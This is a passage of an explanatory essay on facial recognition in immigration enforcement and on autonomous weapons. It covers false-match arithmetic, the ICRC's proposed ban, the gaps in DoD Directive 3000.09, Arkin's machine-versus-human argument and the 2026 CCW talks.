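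The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has defended the app as lawful and accurate and said it uses a deliberately high matching threshold. A high threshold would be necessary, because in a gallery of 200 million images, an algorithm with a false match rate of 1 in 10 million would produce about 20 false matches in each search for someone who isn't enrolled, if the comparisons are independent. Keeping the false positive identification rate to 1 in 1,000 would require a false match rate of 1 in 200 billion. Outsiders can't calculate the app's precision, because the Department's assurance doesn't show how close the app comes to that rate and nobody has published how many of the people scanned are deportable.

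The app can also clear people. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* describes how agents in Chicago stopped a man named Gutiérrez, who had no identification on him, and accepted that he had been telling the truth after they photographed his face. The app shows no information about someone whose face isn't in the records (Just Futures Law, 2026), so it can't help them in this way, even though a missing match is not evidence that they are in the country illegally.

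Officials have some reason to be wary of birth certificates, which carry no photograph and can be forged or borrowed. But weak evidence should still affect their judgment. Suppose a match leaves odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, that a man is the deportable person named on the screen, and he then produces a convincing birth certificate. If half of wrongly matched citizens could do so but only one deportable person in 100 could, the certificate lowers the odds to 9 to 50, and an officer who ignores it would be acting on a probability of 90% when the evidence supports 15%.

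A correct match doesn't show that a person can be deported, either. Just Futures Law warns that the databases may hold inaccurate data. If a man has become a citizen but his record is out of date, the app can identify him correctly and still give officers the wrong immigration status. He loses hours or days if officers detain him while someone checks his papers, but deporting him before that check could harm him far more.

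### Banning weapons that select people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so the user doesn't know in advance exactly whom or what it will hit.

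The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence of a person or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawfully killing people, including wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

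Better recognition can't fully answer the point about surrender, because whether a soldier is a lawful target depends on what he is doing now as well as on who he is. A system could identify an enemy soldier with certainty and still kill him unlawfully if he had just put his hands up.

For objects, the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This would exclude a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily. The restriction would remove many ambiguous targets, but it wouldn't have saved the Patriots' victims, because the software mistook their aircraft for missiles, which are military by nature.

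Some supporters of a ban also have a moral objection that would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), calls it "morally repugnant" for a machine to take a life without human control and judgement.

### Requiring human judgement

US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, and against what kind of target.

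The directive has stronger rules on testing. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A substantial change in the algorithm, targets or surroundings requires a new review, which is a sensible response to population shift.

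The directive has two gaps that matter for the cases above. It exempts operator-supervised systems from the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. A Patriot battery protecting a base would qualify. The directive also covers only weapon systems, so software that just gives analysts a list of names may fall outside it, even if the analysts approve every name. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system.

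The January 2023 version of the directive is the most recent one listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but it may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect people if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. There is a case for speed, because AI changes faster than a directive revised once a decade, but hurried testing is especially likely to miss the rare errors that kill people.

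### Comparing machines with people

A third position is that armies should be allowed to use a machine wherever it makes fewer mistakes than people do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defended a version of it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, and that it doesn't act out of anger or revenge.

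One strong example supports his view. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had full control, but some of them misread the ship's computer and reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship as if to attack. The computer had correctly recorded it as climbing.

The principle seems reasonable to me, since a rule that let more innocent people die so that humans could make the mistakes would be hard to defend to the victims. But one case doesn't give an error rate, and showing that a machine is safer would take evidence that no army has published:

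1. People and the machine would have to judge the same cases, including wounded and surrendering soldiers, civilians with tools that look like weapons, and enemies trying to deceive them.
2. Investigators independent of the attacking force would have to establish who each person really was. An army that counts everyone it kills as a militant will find that it makes no mistakes.
3. The test would have to be large. If soldiers wrongly attack one in 100,000 of the non-targets they encounter, the rule of three requires 300,000 independent encounters without an error to show that the machine is no worse, and three million to show that it is ten times better.
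4. The comparison would have to include people using the machine as an aid, since a person with good software may do better than either alone.

Much of this testing could be done without firing. An army could run the software in the background during exercises and patrols, record what it would have attacked and compare that with what investigators later found. For missile defence, 41,000 friendly flights in a month would provide plenty of non-targets, although there would still be few real missiles.

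A lower error rate per decision might not mean fewer deaths. If software halves the error rate but lets an army carry out ten times as many attacks, wrongful attacks rise fivefold. Copies of the same software can also repeat one mistake on many battlefields before anyone notices, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary more. The fair comparison is therefore between total harm with and without the software, including any harm it prevents by stopping enemy attacks.

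### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed these questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later the Convention's review conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

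JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the US, Russia and other military powers prevented the conference from agreeing on a treaty mandate. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

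The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

By the summer of 2026, the experts' draft required realistic testing, predictability and human control, and the ICRC wants to keep those requirements. The draft did not include the ban on targeting people.
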